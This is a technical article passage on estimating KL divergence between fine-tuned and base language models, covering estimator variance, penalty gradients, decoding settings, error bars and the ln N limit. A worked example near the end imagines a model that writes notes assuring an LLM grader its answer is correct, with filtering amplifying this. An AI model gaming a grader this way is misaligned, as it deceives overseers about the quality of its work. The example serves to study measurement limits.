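The theorem also failed in these data, with k1 having lower variance than the Rao–Blackwellised estimator on 1.5% of the 4,096 prompts. For Tülu-3 the share was 12.3%. If each pair had 512 prompts, as the total suggests, the Tülu-3 pair accounts for practically all the exceptions. The increase in variance on the affected prompts was small, with a median of 13%, and fitting α turned it into a reduction of about 3%. The Rao–Blackwellised estimator is therefore a good default for fine-tuned models, but the developer should compare its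 standard error with that of k1, especially when the model closely follows a filter.

### Cost and partial access

Computing the exact divergence adds little computation. To generate one token, a model multiplies an internal vector of d numbers by a matrix with a row for every vocabulary item. This takes about d operations per item, with d often in the thousands, and the exact divergence adds only a few operations per item. Amini and colleagues conclude that the total running time is of the same order as for k1, since both methods require sampling the text and running the base model over it.

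The main constraint is memory. For an answer of 500 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, one model's distributions contain 50 million numbers, or 200 megabytes at four bytes each. k1 needs only the sampled tokens' probabilities, which take 2 kilobytes. When measuring a finished model, a developer can run both models side by side, compute the divergences for a block of positions and discard the distributions. This is harder during training, because the software often generates the text first and compares the policies later. According to *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, the software must then store the sampling policy's whole next-token distribution for the full calculation. It can save memory by instead storing a few extra tokens drawn at each prefix, with their probabilities, and averaging over those.

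#### Keeping only the most likely tokens

Another saving is to keep the k most likely tokens at each position. The error depends on what happens to the rest, the tail. Suppose that the top k tokens hold 90% of the fine-tuned policy's probability and 99% of the base policy's, and that the two policies agree on the proportions within each group. The exact divergence is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.01) = −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.144 nats.

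Dropping the tail leaves −0.086, which is not even a possible value for a divergence. In other cases truncation gives too high a figure.

Treating the whole tail as one extra token avoids negative values. In this example it gives exactly 0.144 nats. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that the result is in general a lower bound. It falls short by the fine-tuned policy's tail probability times the KL divergence between the two policies within the tail. The paper reports a tail probability of at most 1% at k = 100 for modern language models and describes the error as small. The error is usually small for one token, but it adds up over an output. With a tail probability of 1% and a divergence of 0.5 nats within the tail, the estimate is 0.005 nats too low at each position and 2.5 nats too low over a 500-token answer, which is almost the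 entire nominal KL divergence of the 1-in-16 filter.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) removes the truncation bias by drawing one token from the tail and adding its log-ratio, multiplied by the tail's probability, to the exact sum over the top k. Zhang and Ba suggest this correction for small k but consider plain truncation acceptable for large k, because they care about the error in a training step and the random tail token adds noise. In a final measurement, the noise averages out over thousands of tokens but the bias does not, so the correction is worth using there.

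#### When only the sampled token's probability is available

Some model interfaces return only the probability of each token in the text. That rules out the Rao–Blackwellised estimator, because D(y<t) contains a term for every token in the vocabulary. If both models can score the text, the developer can still compute k1, which is unbiased. The developer can also compute a two-way divergence at each position, between the sampled token and all other tokens combined. This is never negative, but it is only a lower bound on the position's full divergence.

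If an interface returns only the top k tokens, the developer has to check that both models' lists contain the same tokens. A token that fine-tuning has made likely may be missing from the base model's list, which leaves its log-ratio unknown, and that log-ratio is often the largest at that position.

### A good value can come with a bad gradient

When a KL estimate serves as a training penalty, its gradient determines how the penalty changes the model's parameters. As explained in the section on the chain rule, the gradient of a penalty added to the loss leaves out changes in how often the model produces each output. Subtracting the penalty from the reward accounts only for those changes, not for changes in the estimate for a given output.

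A single coin toss shows how much the results can differ. The base coin is fair, and the current policy produces heads with probability q = 0.9. The true KL divergence rises with q at a rate of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, so a correct penalty pushes q back towards 0.5 with that strength. The middle column gives each estimator's average gradient, and the last column gives the outcome when Shah and colleagues trained language models in the same four ways.

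| Penalty | Gradient for the coin | Outcome in language models |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 2.20 | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 in the loss | 4.44 | Stable |
| k3 in the reward | −2.25 | Partial or complete collapse |

All four use an estimator with the right average value. The zero for k1 in the loss holds for any policy. Differentiating the log-ratio of a fixed output gives the gradient of ln πθ(y), and its average is

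Σ πθ(y) ∇ ln πθ(y) = ∇ Σ πθ(y) = ∇ 1 = 0.

The penalty therefore adds noise to training without restraining the policy. The same fact makes it correct to put k1 in the reward, because the term this omits is zero.

Shah and colleagues show that with k3 in the loss, the average gradient for each next-token distribution along the model's own text is that of the opposite divergence, KL(π0‖πθ). This still pulls the model towards the base, though with a different strength. With k3 in the reward, the average is the correct gradient minus that opposite one. For the coin, the subtracted gradient is larger, so the penalty drives the policy further from the base. The policy has almost stopped producing tails, so tails has a large r and receives a k3 penalty of 2.39, compared with 0.14 for heads, and training makes tails even rarer.

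For this coin, the squared estimator k2 averages 0.29 nats instead of the true 0.37, but it gives the correct gradient of 2.20 when used in the loss.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics problems, at four penalty coefficients from 0.05 to 1. With k1 in the loss, training was unstable at some coefficients for Qwen and at all but one for Llama. The stable Qwen runs performed much like training without a penalty, as expected from the zero gradient. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every coefficient. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, but at a coefficient of 0.05, k1 in the reward performed better, by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and by 16% and 4% for Llama.

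Other researchers dispute that k1 in the reward should be the general default. GRPO divides each answer's reward by the spread of rewards in its group, and Yao and colleagues show that subtracting the penalty before this division changes the objective. They apply the penalty after the division instead, penalizing each token for its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens. Shah and colleagues used a method without that division in their main experiments, so the two findings are compatible. Zhang and Ba argue that for long reasoning texts with reliable rewards, a token should not be penalized for later divergence, and they put a token-level penalty in the loss. Their reported gains also depend on a second change, a reference model that slowly follows the policy, so the gains are only indirect evidence for their argument.

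#### Rao–Blackwellised gradients and the Pareto front

Amini and colleagues derived a Rao–Blackwellised gradient that includes each token's effect on later prefixes, and used it to train GPT-2 to write positive reviews. Across five runs with each method, rewards and divergences varied considerably with the k1 gradient and much less with the new one. They then trained 18 models with each method at penalty coefficients between 0.01 and 0.1, and plotted reward against KL divergence. A model is on the Pareto front if no other model has both higher reward and lower divergence. The Rao–Blackwellised method produced 76% of the models on the joint front, and 95% of those with a divergence below 5 nats. Both results were statistically significant.

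This is good evidence for one small model and one task. The new method is useful even without the faulty variance theorem, because its gradient is unbiased. Re and colleagues also found lower gradient variance than with plain sampling in every comparison, by up to 89%.

#### The penalty coefficient does not give the divergence

A KL coefficient of 0.1 can produce a correct penalty, no penalty or a push away from the base policy, depending on the estimator and where the software applies it. Even a correct penalty leads to different divergences on different prompts. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the best policy at a coefficient of 0.1 multiplies the odds of passing by e^10, or about 22,000. Its divergence from the base policy is almost 2.77 nats on a prompt where the base policy passes 1 time in 16, and about 0.1 nats on a prompt where it passes 90% of the time.

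If every answer in a group passes, the rewards after subtracting the penalty differ only through the penalty, so GRPO's division by their spread cancels the penalty's coefficient. With a moving reference such as Zhang and Ba's, the logged penalty may stay small while the model moves far from π0. To find the realised divergence, the developer has to draw fresh outputs from the final model and compare that model with the original base policy.

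## When the samples are not the policy's own, and how to state the error

The estimators described so far require outputs from the fine-tuned policy and the exact probabilities with which it produced them. Developers often have other text, such as the training set, outputs saved from an earlier checkpoint, or answers generated at a low temperature. The average log-ratio over such text still converges as the sample grows, but usually not to KL(πθ‖π0).

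### What the log-ratio measures on other text

Let s be the distribution that the samples came from. For any output y that s can produce,

ln [πθ(y)/π0(y)] = ln [s(y)/π0(y)] − ln [s(y)/πθ(y)],

because s(y) cancels on the right. Averaging both sides over outputs from s gives

E_s[ln (πθ/π0)] = KL(s‖π0) − KL(s‖πθ),

as long as both divergences are finite. The average log-ratio therefore measures how much closer the text is to the fine-tuned policy than to the base policy. It is negative whenever the text is closer to the base.

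For example, take the 1-in-16 filter and a fine-tuned model that still gives some failing answers but otherwise keeps the base policy's proportions:

| Source of the samples | Average log-ratio | 10% failures, nats | 1% failures, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned policy | KL(πθ‖π0) | 2.18 | 2.69 |
| Base policy | −KL(π0‖πθ) | −1.93 | −4.08 |
| Fresh filtered answers | ln(1/w) − KL(πF‖πθ) | 2.67 | 2.76 |

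Averaging the log-ratio over samples from the base policy gives the divergence in the opposite direction, with a minus sign. Averaging it over fresh filtered answers gives the drop in loss on held-out filtered answers since the start of training, in nats per answer. On average, this drop is at most the nominal value, ln(1/w), whatever the model has learned.

In the table, averaging the log-ratio over fresh filtered answers overstates the realised divergence, but it can also understate it badly. Suppose ten equally likely answers pass the filter, and the fine-tuned model gives one of them 91% of the time and each of the others 1%. The model's divergence from the base policy is 4.57 nats, but the average log-ratio over fresh filtered answers is only 0.92, because nine-tenths of them are answers the model now rarely gives.

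The limit of ln(1/w) does not apply to training answers the model has memorised. Suppose the model repeats each of ten training answers 1% of the time, the base policy gave each of them a probability of e^(−100), and the model otherwise follows the base policy. The training answers then have an average log-ratio of 95.4 nats, while the model's true divergence is 9.4 nats.

### Decoding settings

Text-generation software often changes a model's next-token probabilities before drawing a token. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the more likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The resulting distribution, d, is the policy that users of the model interact with.

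If a developer draws text from d but scores it with the model's unmodified probabilities, the average log-ratio is KL(d‖π0) − KL(d‖πθ). This understates the deployed policy's divergence by KL(d‖πθ) and can be negative.

For example, a single position might have three possible tokens, A, B and C. The base policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned policy gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

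| Decoding | Probabilities used for A, B, C | Scored with unmodified probabilities, nats | Scored with the probabilities used, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 | −0.047 | 0.010 |
| Top-p of 0.75 | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | −0.114 | 0.109 |
| Always the likeliest token | 1, 0, 0 | −0.182 | 0.511 |

Top-p sampling never draws C, the only token that fine-tuning made more likely, so every log-ratio in the average is zero or negative. More samples do not correct this. After 1,000 draws the standard error is 0.003 nats, so the wrong value of −0.114 looks precise. Over 100 such tokens, the error grows to 22 nats.

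The problem is harder to notice with the control-variate estimator k3 than with k1, whose negative sign is at least a warning. On the top-p samples, k3 averages 0.011 nats, which is positive and plausible but is neither the deployed policy's divergence nor the unmodified model's. According to PyTorch's documentation, k3 estimates neither direction of the KL divergence on such samples.

The shortfall from top-p sampling at one position is ln(1/m), where m is the total probability of the tokens kept. With p = 0.95 this is at most 0.051 nats, but it can add up to 26 nats over 500 tokens. The sum is usually much smaller, since at many positions a single token has nearly all the probability.

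#### Minimum lengths and negative penalties

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* names two generation settings that can make a measured KL negative. One is top-k sampling, which keeps the k most likely tokens and has the same effect as top-p. The other is a minimum length, which blocks the stop token until the answer is long enough. Suppose that the base policy would stop with probability 0.1 at some point and the fine-tuned policy with probability 0.9. If the software blocks the stop token, every other token has a log-ratio of about ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.2. (The FAQ describes a model that makes stopping very unlikely, but that would raise the figure.)

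During training, a negative KL estimate turns the penalty into a bonus, and the FAQ notes that exploiting this bug can be much easier for the model than learning the task. It recommends pure sampling, with no top-k, top-p or minimum length. In the forum thread *Unstable PPO training*, a user posted a log with a KL estimate of −5,529.82 and the library's warning that incorrect generation settings sometimes cause such values. The bound on negative k1 averages rules out chance as the explanation.

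#### The repair

The developer first has to decide which policy the KL estimate should describe. To measure πθ itself, the developer samples at temperature 1 without truncation. To measure the deployed policy, the developer applies the deployment temperature and truncation to the fine-tuned model's distribution at every position, rescales the result to sum to 1, and uses the resulting probability of the sampled token.

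Software defaults make this easy to get wrong. The widely used inference engine vLLM returns log-probabilities computed before temperature scaling and penalties unless the user changes a setting, according to its *v1 guide*. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, recommend that the sampler report the distribution it actually drew from. They also recommend passing on token IDs instead of text, because converting tokens to text and back can produce a different sequence.

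The developer also has to decide whether to truncate the base policy. Truncating both policies makes the divergence infinite if the fine-tuned policy keeps a token that the base policy discards. Leaving the base policy unmodified avoids this.

A comparison with a filter also depends on the settings used to generate the answers being filtered. The acceptance rate w measures only the selection among the outputs the filter received. If those outputs came from a truncated base policy, the filtered policy's divergence from the unmodified π0 is ln(1/w) plus the divergence added by truncation. Discarding 2% of the probability at each of 200 positions adds 4.0 nats, more than the 2.77 nats from a 1-in-16 filter. A model fine-tuned on such answers learns both the truncation and the selection.

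### Samples from an earlier checkpoint

Generating text takes a lot of compute, so developers may want to reuse outputs saved earlier in training. The identity shows that this can be very misleading. Suppose every token is a coin toss that lands heads 50% of the time under the base policy, 55% at the earlier checkpoint and 60% under the current policy. Over 100 tokens, the current policy's divergence from the base is 2.01 nats. The earlier checkpoint's outputs give an average log-ratio between the current and base policies of −0.01, because that checkpoint lies almost exactly midway between the two.

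Importance weighting corrects the average by giving more weight to outputs that the current policy produces more often than the source did. With ρ(y) = πθ(y)/s(y), the estimator is the average of ρ(y) ln [πθ(y)/π0(y)] over samples from s. Its expected value is

Σ s(y) × [πθ(y)/s(y)] × ln [πθ(y)/π0(y)] = KL(πθ‖π0),

so it is unbiased if s can produce every output that πθ can.

The difficulty is that ρ is a product of one ratio per token. *VESPO* (2026), a method for training on reused samples, starts from the observation that the variance of this product grows exponentially with length. The usual way to express the damage is the effective sample size, which Swift's *training inference mismatch* guide defines as a fraction,

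1 / E[(ρ/E[ρ])²].

It is 1 when all weights are equal and close to 0 when a few outputs dominate. For the coins, each token multiplies it by 0.99:

| Tokens per output | True KL, nats | Effective sample size | Effective number out of 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.01 | 37% | 3,660 |
| 400 | 8.05 | 1.8% | 180 |
| 1,000 | 20.1 | 0.004% | 0.4 |

The two policies differ by only 0.005 nats per token, but when outputs are 1,000 tokens long, a sample of 10,000 outputs is practically useless. A typical output then has a weight of about 0.006, and the average weight is 1 only because very rare outputs have enormous weights. If the sample contains none of these, its average weight is far below 1, which is a simple sign of failure. The effective sample size calculated from the sample is a less reliable check because it cannot fall below one.

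*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) notes that clipping the large weights reduces the variance but introduces a bias. Taking the nth root of ρ, where n is the output's length in tokens, also introduces a bias, because outputs of different lengths with the same per-token statistics then receive the same weight although their true weights differ.

Another common shortcut is to weight each token by its own ratio alone. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, corrects k3 this way for samples from an older policy and calls the result unbiased. The estimate is unbiased for the next-token divergence after a given prefix, but the prefixes still come from the older policy. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this distinction for a similar ratio. In the two-token example from the section on the chain rule, weighting base-policy samples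 token by token gives an average of 0.69 nats, while weighting them by the ratio for the whole output gives the correct 0.43.

Training experiments suggest that old samples quickly become less useful. Li and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on samples from its initial weights. At step 11, the effective sample size of the ratio between new and old weights fell below one half. After that, the gap between the importance-weighted run and ordinary training was larger than the gap between two independent ordinary runs. They also observed collapses that did not show up in a KL measured on the old policy's prefixes. For a finished model, drawing fresh outputs is almost always a better use of effort than reusing old ones.

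### Differences between inference and training software

Even fresh outputs may come from a slightly different policy than the one that scores them. Developers usually generate text with an inference engine such as vLLM and compute probabilities with separate training software. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders, and rounding after each step can make their probabilities differ slightly.

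Rounding alone can change the text a model generates. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, describes sending the same prompt to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times, with the model always choosing the most likely token. This produced 80 distinct answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The post attributes the variation to changes in how many requests the server processes together, which alter the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding.

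Measurements of the gap between the two kinds of software show small averages and large exceptions:

- In a training run by Thinking Machines Lab, the KL between sampler and trainer stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes. It was exactly zero once both used identical arithmetic.
- *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports small average differences in log-probability for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but differences near 1 nat for some tokens. In an example from a larger model, the two programs disagreed about the likeliest next token.
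- Yao, Liu and colleagues, in an early report on the problem, found tokens to which one program gave a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0.
- Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, found that the gap for whole answers grows with their length. It was about 24 times smaller with the number format FP16 than with the more common BF16, which stores fewer digits. They sampled at temperature 1 without top-p for this comparison, so that decoding would not add to the gap.

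The first of these figures is probably per token, and so would add up to 1 nat over an answer of 1,000 tokens. Whether this distorts a measured divergence depends on how the developer scores the text. Inference engines return log-probabilities along with the text, and a developer might use those for the fine-tuned model and score only the base model with the training software. An unchanged model would then appear to have moved by 1 nat, more than a third of the 1-in-16 filter's nominal divergence. Scoring both models with the same software and number format removes this error, since an unchanged model then gives exactly zero. The text still comes from a slightly different policy, but rounding errors are mostly unrelated to what fine-tuning changed, so their effect on the average should be small.

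A developer can measure the problem by running the whole procedure with the base model in place of the fine-tuned one. The average log-ratio alone may miss a mismatch, because positive and negative differences cancel. In one run from the *Zero-Mismatch Reference* experiments, the KL estimates stayed close to those of a run without mismatch for about 700 steps while the reward was already falling. The mean and maximum absolute differences per token are better indicators.

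Exact agreement between the two programs is possible, but it slows generation. Thinking Machines Lab took 42 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers using arithmetic that does not depend on the number of requests, compared with 26 seconds by default. That arithmetic may not be enough if the two programs divide the model among different numbers of processors. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025), it reduced the gap only slightly, and removing the gap required a further redesign.

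### Error bars for many prompts

Once the samples and probabilities match, the remaining error is random. Suppose that a developer draws P prompts at random, generates M outputs for each, averages the estimates within each prompt and then averages over prompts. The variance of the result is

σ_b²/P + σ_w²/(PM).

Here σ_b is the standard deviation of the true divergence across prompts, and σ_w² is the average variance of a single-output estimate within a prompt. Sampling more outputs per prompt shrinks only the second term, as does using a better estimator, which lowers σ_w.

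The film-review experiment by Amini and colleagues suggests values of σ_w of about 3.6 nats for k1 and 2.5 nats for the Rao–Blackwellised estimator. The table combines these with two assumed values of σ_b:

| Prompts × outputs | Estimator | Standard error if σ_b = 3 | Standard error if σ_b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | k1 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 100 × 10 | k1 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 100 × 10 | Rao–Blackwellised | 0.31 | 0.09 |
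| 100 × 100 | k1 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 × 1 | k1 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 × 1 | Rao–Blackwellised | 0.12 | 0.08 |

When prompts differ a lot, 1,000 outputs from 1,000 prompts give half the standard error of 10,000 outputs from 100 prompts. With only 100 prompts, the standard error can't fall below 0.30 nats, regardless of the estimator or the number of outputs. When prompts are similar, changing the estimator helps more than spreading the same 1,000 outputs over more prompts.

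For a fixed total number of outputs, one output per prompt always gives the lowest variance. Several outputs per prompt make sense if prompts are scarce or hard to obtain. If a new prompt takes as many resources as c outputs, the best number of outputs per prompt is √c × σ_w/σ_b, which is about 4 for c = 10 and the values in the first column. A developer also needs at least two outputs for some prompts to estimate σ_w and σ_b separately. A trial with 50 prompts and four outputs each is enough for a rough plan. The average variance within prompts estimates σ_w², and subtracting a quarter of it from the variance of the prompt averages gives an estimate of σ_b².

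If the prompts are a complete benchmark and the claim is only about that benchmark, the first term disappears. The spreads that Amini and colleagues report also leave out this term, because they repeated the estimate on the same 512 prompts. Ten samples per prompt cut their spread for k1 to about a third. If σ_b were 3 nats, however, the standard error for film reviews in general would fall only from 0.21 to 0.14.

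#### Resampling by prompt

Outputs for the same prompt share that prompt's divergence, so they are not independent evidence about the average over prompts. In the first case above, treating the 100 × 10 outputs as 1,000 independent ones gives a standard error of 0.15 nats, less than half the correct 0.32.

For a simple average, the correct standard error is the standard deviation of the P prompt averages divided by √P. The bootstrap gives the same result and also works for more complicated figures, such as a pooled mean per token. The developer draws P prompts from the sample with replacement, takes all the outputs of each prompt, and recomputes the figure. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an approximate 95% interval. If several prompts are about the same document, the developer should resample documents instead.

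The same method can test whether a model's divergence differs from its filter's nominal divergence. For each prompt, we subtract the estimated nominal divergence from the average log-ratio, then average and resample these differences. Both quantities tend to be high on hard prompts, and this shared variation cancels in the difference, so the interval will be narrower than one calculated from two separate sets of prompts.

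Resampling cannot reveal rare outputs that the sample missed, or errors that affect every output, such as using the wrong decoding probabilities. It also does not account for the randomness of training. A second model fine-tuned on the same data with a different random seed may have a different divergence, and measuring this variation requires more training runs.

### What to report

Another researcher can reproduce a KL figure only with the following information:

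- the two model checkpoints, the direction of the divergence and the unit
- the source and number of the prompts, and how the average weights them
- the policy that generated the outputs, with its temperature, top-p, top-k, minimum length and length cap
- whether the scoring applied the same settings, for each of the two models
- the software and number format used for generation and for scoring
- the estimator, and whether the figure is a sum over each output or a mean per token
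- the average output length, the treatment of the stop token and the share of outputs cut off
- the number of outputs per prompt, and a standard error that states whether it covers new prompts or only these
- for a comparison with a filter, the acceptance rates by prompt, the decoding settings used before filtering, and the share of prompts with no passing answer.

A developer could report most of this in two sentences, for example: "KL(πθ‖π0) is 2.41 nats per answer, with a standard error of 0.15 over 1,000 randomly chosen held-out prompts with one answer each. We sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, capped answers at 1,024 tokens (2% reached the cap), scored both models in BF16 with the same software, and summed k1 over all tokens, including the stop token."

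## When the demonstrator's own probabilities are unknown

The estimators so far compare the fine-tuned policy with the base policy, and both can assign a probability to any text. A developer may care more about the divergence from the people who wrote the demonstrations, for example to claim that the model still answers as they would. Nobody can compute this divergence directly, because people supply examples without probabilities. Developers therefore usually measure the divergence from a model of the demonstrators.

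### What the usual figure leaves out

For any output, ln(πθ/πD) is the sum of ln(πθ/π0) and ln(π0/πD). Averaging over the fine-tuned policy's outputs gives

KL(πθ‖πD) = E_πθ[ln(πθ/π0)] + E_πθ[ln(π0/πD)],

as long as both averages are finite. The average of ln(πθ/π0) is KL(πθ‖π0), which k1 estimates. The average of ln(π0/πD) compares how likely the fine-tuned model's outputs are under the base policy and under the demonstrators. Estimating it would require the demonstrators' probability of writing text that a machine wrote.

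This unmeasured average can have either sign. Suppose the base policy produces gibberish 10% of the time and otherwise matches the demonstrators, who never produce gibberish. A filter that removes only the gibberish gives KL(πθ‖π0) = 0.105 nats, but it makes the policy identical to πD, so the unmeasured average is −0.105 nats. KL(πθ‖π0) is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on KL(πθ‖πD).

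### Why a low imitation loss does not help

Training on demonstrations lowers the average of −ln π0 over the demonstrators' text. This loss equals KL(πD‖π0) plus the entropy of πD, which is fixed but unknown. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) states more generally that demonstrations let us evaluate the divergence of the expert from the learned policy, but not the reverse. This is slightly too strong, because the entropy is unknown. Held-out demonstrations can show which of two imitators is closer to the demonstrators, but not how close it is.

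KL(πD‖π0) also barely changes when the base policy puts a small amount of probability on things that no demonstrator does. Suppose the base policy copies the demonstrators perfectly, except that once in 10,000 outputs it replaces the answer with a note assuring the grader that the answer is correct. The demonstrators would do this once in a trillion outputs. KL(πD‖π0) is then −ln(1 − 0.0001), or 0.0001 nats per answer. The loss on a long answer can exceed 100 nats, so nobody would notice the difference.

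Now suppose that the grader is a language model that always accepts the note, and that it passes 1 output in 16 overall. The developer filters, trains a model that matches the filtered policy exactly, and repeats the process with the new model at the same acceptance rate. Each round makes the note 16 times as common:

| Rounds | Share of notes | KL(πθ‖π0), nats | Unmeasured average, nats | KL(πθ‖πD), nats |
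|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 2.77 | 0.03 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 2.6% | 5.55 | 0.47 | 6.02 |
| 3 | 41% | 8.32 | 7.55 | 15.86 |

After three rounds, the measured divergence is only about half the divergence from the demonstrators. A single filter that passes 1 output in 4,096 would have the same effect. If no demonstrator would ever write the note, KL(πθ‖πD) is infinite in every row, even for the base policy.

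An exact filter can multiply an output's probability by at most 1/w, so the note's probability is only 0.16% after one round. Knowing only that KL(πθ‖π0) is 2.77 nats gives a much weaker guarantee, because a policy at that divergence could write the note 37% of the time and keep the base policy's proportions among all other outputs.

### Estimating the divergence from two sets of samples

Some methods need no probabilities from either side. The developer collects equal numbers of demonstrations and fine-tuned outputs and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If c(y) is the ideal classifier's probability that y came from the fine-tuned model, then

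c(y) / [1 − c(y)] = πθ(y) / πD(y).

The logarithm of the classifier's odds therefore estimates the log-ratio, and its average over fresh outputs from πθ estimates KL(πθ‖πD). In *Reliable Estimation of KL Divergence using a Discriminator*, Ghimire, Masoomi and Dy (2021) divide the error in this KL estimate into the noise in the final average, the error from training the classifier on finite data, and the bias that remains if the classifier cannot represent the true ratio.

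A real classifier's average log-odds can be too high or too low. To get a lower bound, the developer can put any bounded function f, such as the classifier's log-odds, into the Donsker–Varadhan inequality:

KL(πθ‖πD) ≥ E_πθ[f] − ln E_πD[e^f].

Let R be the distribution proportional to πD(y)e^f(y). The right-hand side equals KL(πθ‖πD) − KL(πθ‖R), so the bound holds because KL(πθ‖R) is never negative. The two sides are equal when f is the true log-ratio up to an additive constant.

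The inequality holds for exact averages, but the developer must use sample averages. In the example after three rounds, let f be c for the note and 0 for everything else. A set of 10,000 demonstrations almost certainly contains no notes, so the sample average of e^f is 1 and the estimated bound is 0.41c. Training can increase this estimate without limit by raising c. At c = 100, the estimate is 41 nats, far above the true divergence of 15.86, while the exact right-hand side is −31.

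#### Known failures

This method works worst when the two distributions are far apart. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) found in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* that it typically failed when the divergence was above about 20 nats, because a classifier can separate the samples almost perfectly while its ratios are badly wrong. In their simplest test, one bell curve was a million times narrower than the other, and the classifier had the correct form with one unknown parameter. Even with 10,000 samples, the fitted parameter was far from the correct value, and the error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially. If the two curves had the same centre, their divergence was only about 13 nats, so the method can also fail below 20 nats.

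Variance is a problem even for a developer who knows the true ratio. Song and Ermon (2019) proved in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* that the sample average of πθ/πD over n demonstrations has a variance of at least (e^KL − 1)/n. Common lower-bound estimators contain this average or its logarithm. They also tested estimators of mutual information, a KL divergence that measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. On images, no estimator passed all of their consistency checks, such as whether the estimate doubles when the data consist of two independent copies. *MIST* (2025), a newer estimator that learns from many example datasets, approximately passes the check that independent variables give zero but fails the others.

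Demonstrations are usually scarce and model outputs easy to generate, which tempts developers to use samples of different sizes. A simple correction to the odds should account for the difference, but *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) cites numerical evidence of severe bias when the sample sizes differ or the distributions overlap poorly.

#### Possible remedies

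Ghimire and colleagues made their estimates much more stable by penalising complicated classifiers. In the example, a penalty would keep c from growing without limit, but the result would depend on the penalty's strength, since the demonstrations contain no information about how rare the note is.

Rhodes and colleagues build a chain of intermediate datasets between the two distributions, train a classifier on each neighbouring pair and multiply the resulting ratios. They accurately estimated mutual information above 30 nats this way. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) objects that the method trains each classifier on its own pair of datasets but then applies it to samples from the original distributions. Rhodes and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, but it caused no problems in their experiments.

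The objection matters here because the base policy is an obvious intermediate step. A developer can calculate ln(πθ/π0) exactly and needs a classifier only for ln(π0/πD). But a training set of 10,000 base outputs and 10,000 demonstrations will contain about one note, and the classifier must then estimate this term for the fine-tuned model's outputs, 41% of which are notes.

Replacing each text with a list of d numbers, such as a neural network's summary of it, makes the problem smaller, but it is still hard. In *Practical and Consistent Estimation of f-Divergences*, Rubenstein, Bousquet and colleagues report that without strong smoothness assumptions, the error shrinks only as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples. With ten numbers per text, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many samples.

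### The ln N limit

No method can avoid these difficulties entirely. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on estimating the divergence when the developer knows the distribution on the left exactly and has N independent samples from the one on the right. Here, πθ is on the left and the N demonstrations are the samples from the right.

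Their theorem applies to any distribution-free procedure that computes a lower bound on KL(πθ‖πD) from πθ and the samples. Distribution-free means that the bound is correct with probability at least 1 − δ for every possible πθ and πD. For any N of at least 2, such a bound is at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ. At 99% confidence, for example, it exceeds ln N at most 4% of the time, however large the true divergence is.

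The proof uses a hypothetical population in which a few demonstrators copy their answers from the fine-tuned model πθ, so that each demonstration has probability 1/N of coming from it. This mixed population gives every output at least 1/N of its probability under πθ, so the KL divergence of πθ from it is at most ln N. With probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4, a sample of N demonstrations contains no copied answers and is indistinguishable from a sample from honest demonstrators. A procedure that often reported more than ln N for honest demonstrators would therefore do so too often for the mixed population, where that answer is wrong.

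The table gives the smallest N that the theorem permits, e^KL, and the number of demonstrations that Song and Ermon's variance bound requires for a standard error of 0.1 in the average ratio:

| KL(πθ‖πD), nats | Demonstrations for a guaranteed bound this high | Demonstrations for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.77 | 16 | 1,500 |
| 6.76 | 860 | 86,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 2.2 million |
| 20 | 490 million | 49 billion |

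These are minimum requirements, and a practical method may need far more. With 10,000 demonstrations, no guaranteed bound can reliably exceed 9.2 nats. Certifying the example's 15.86 nats would take at least 7.7 million demonstrations. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit for two distributions that are each known only from n samples, so it also applies to developers who cannot see πθ's probabilities either.

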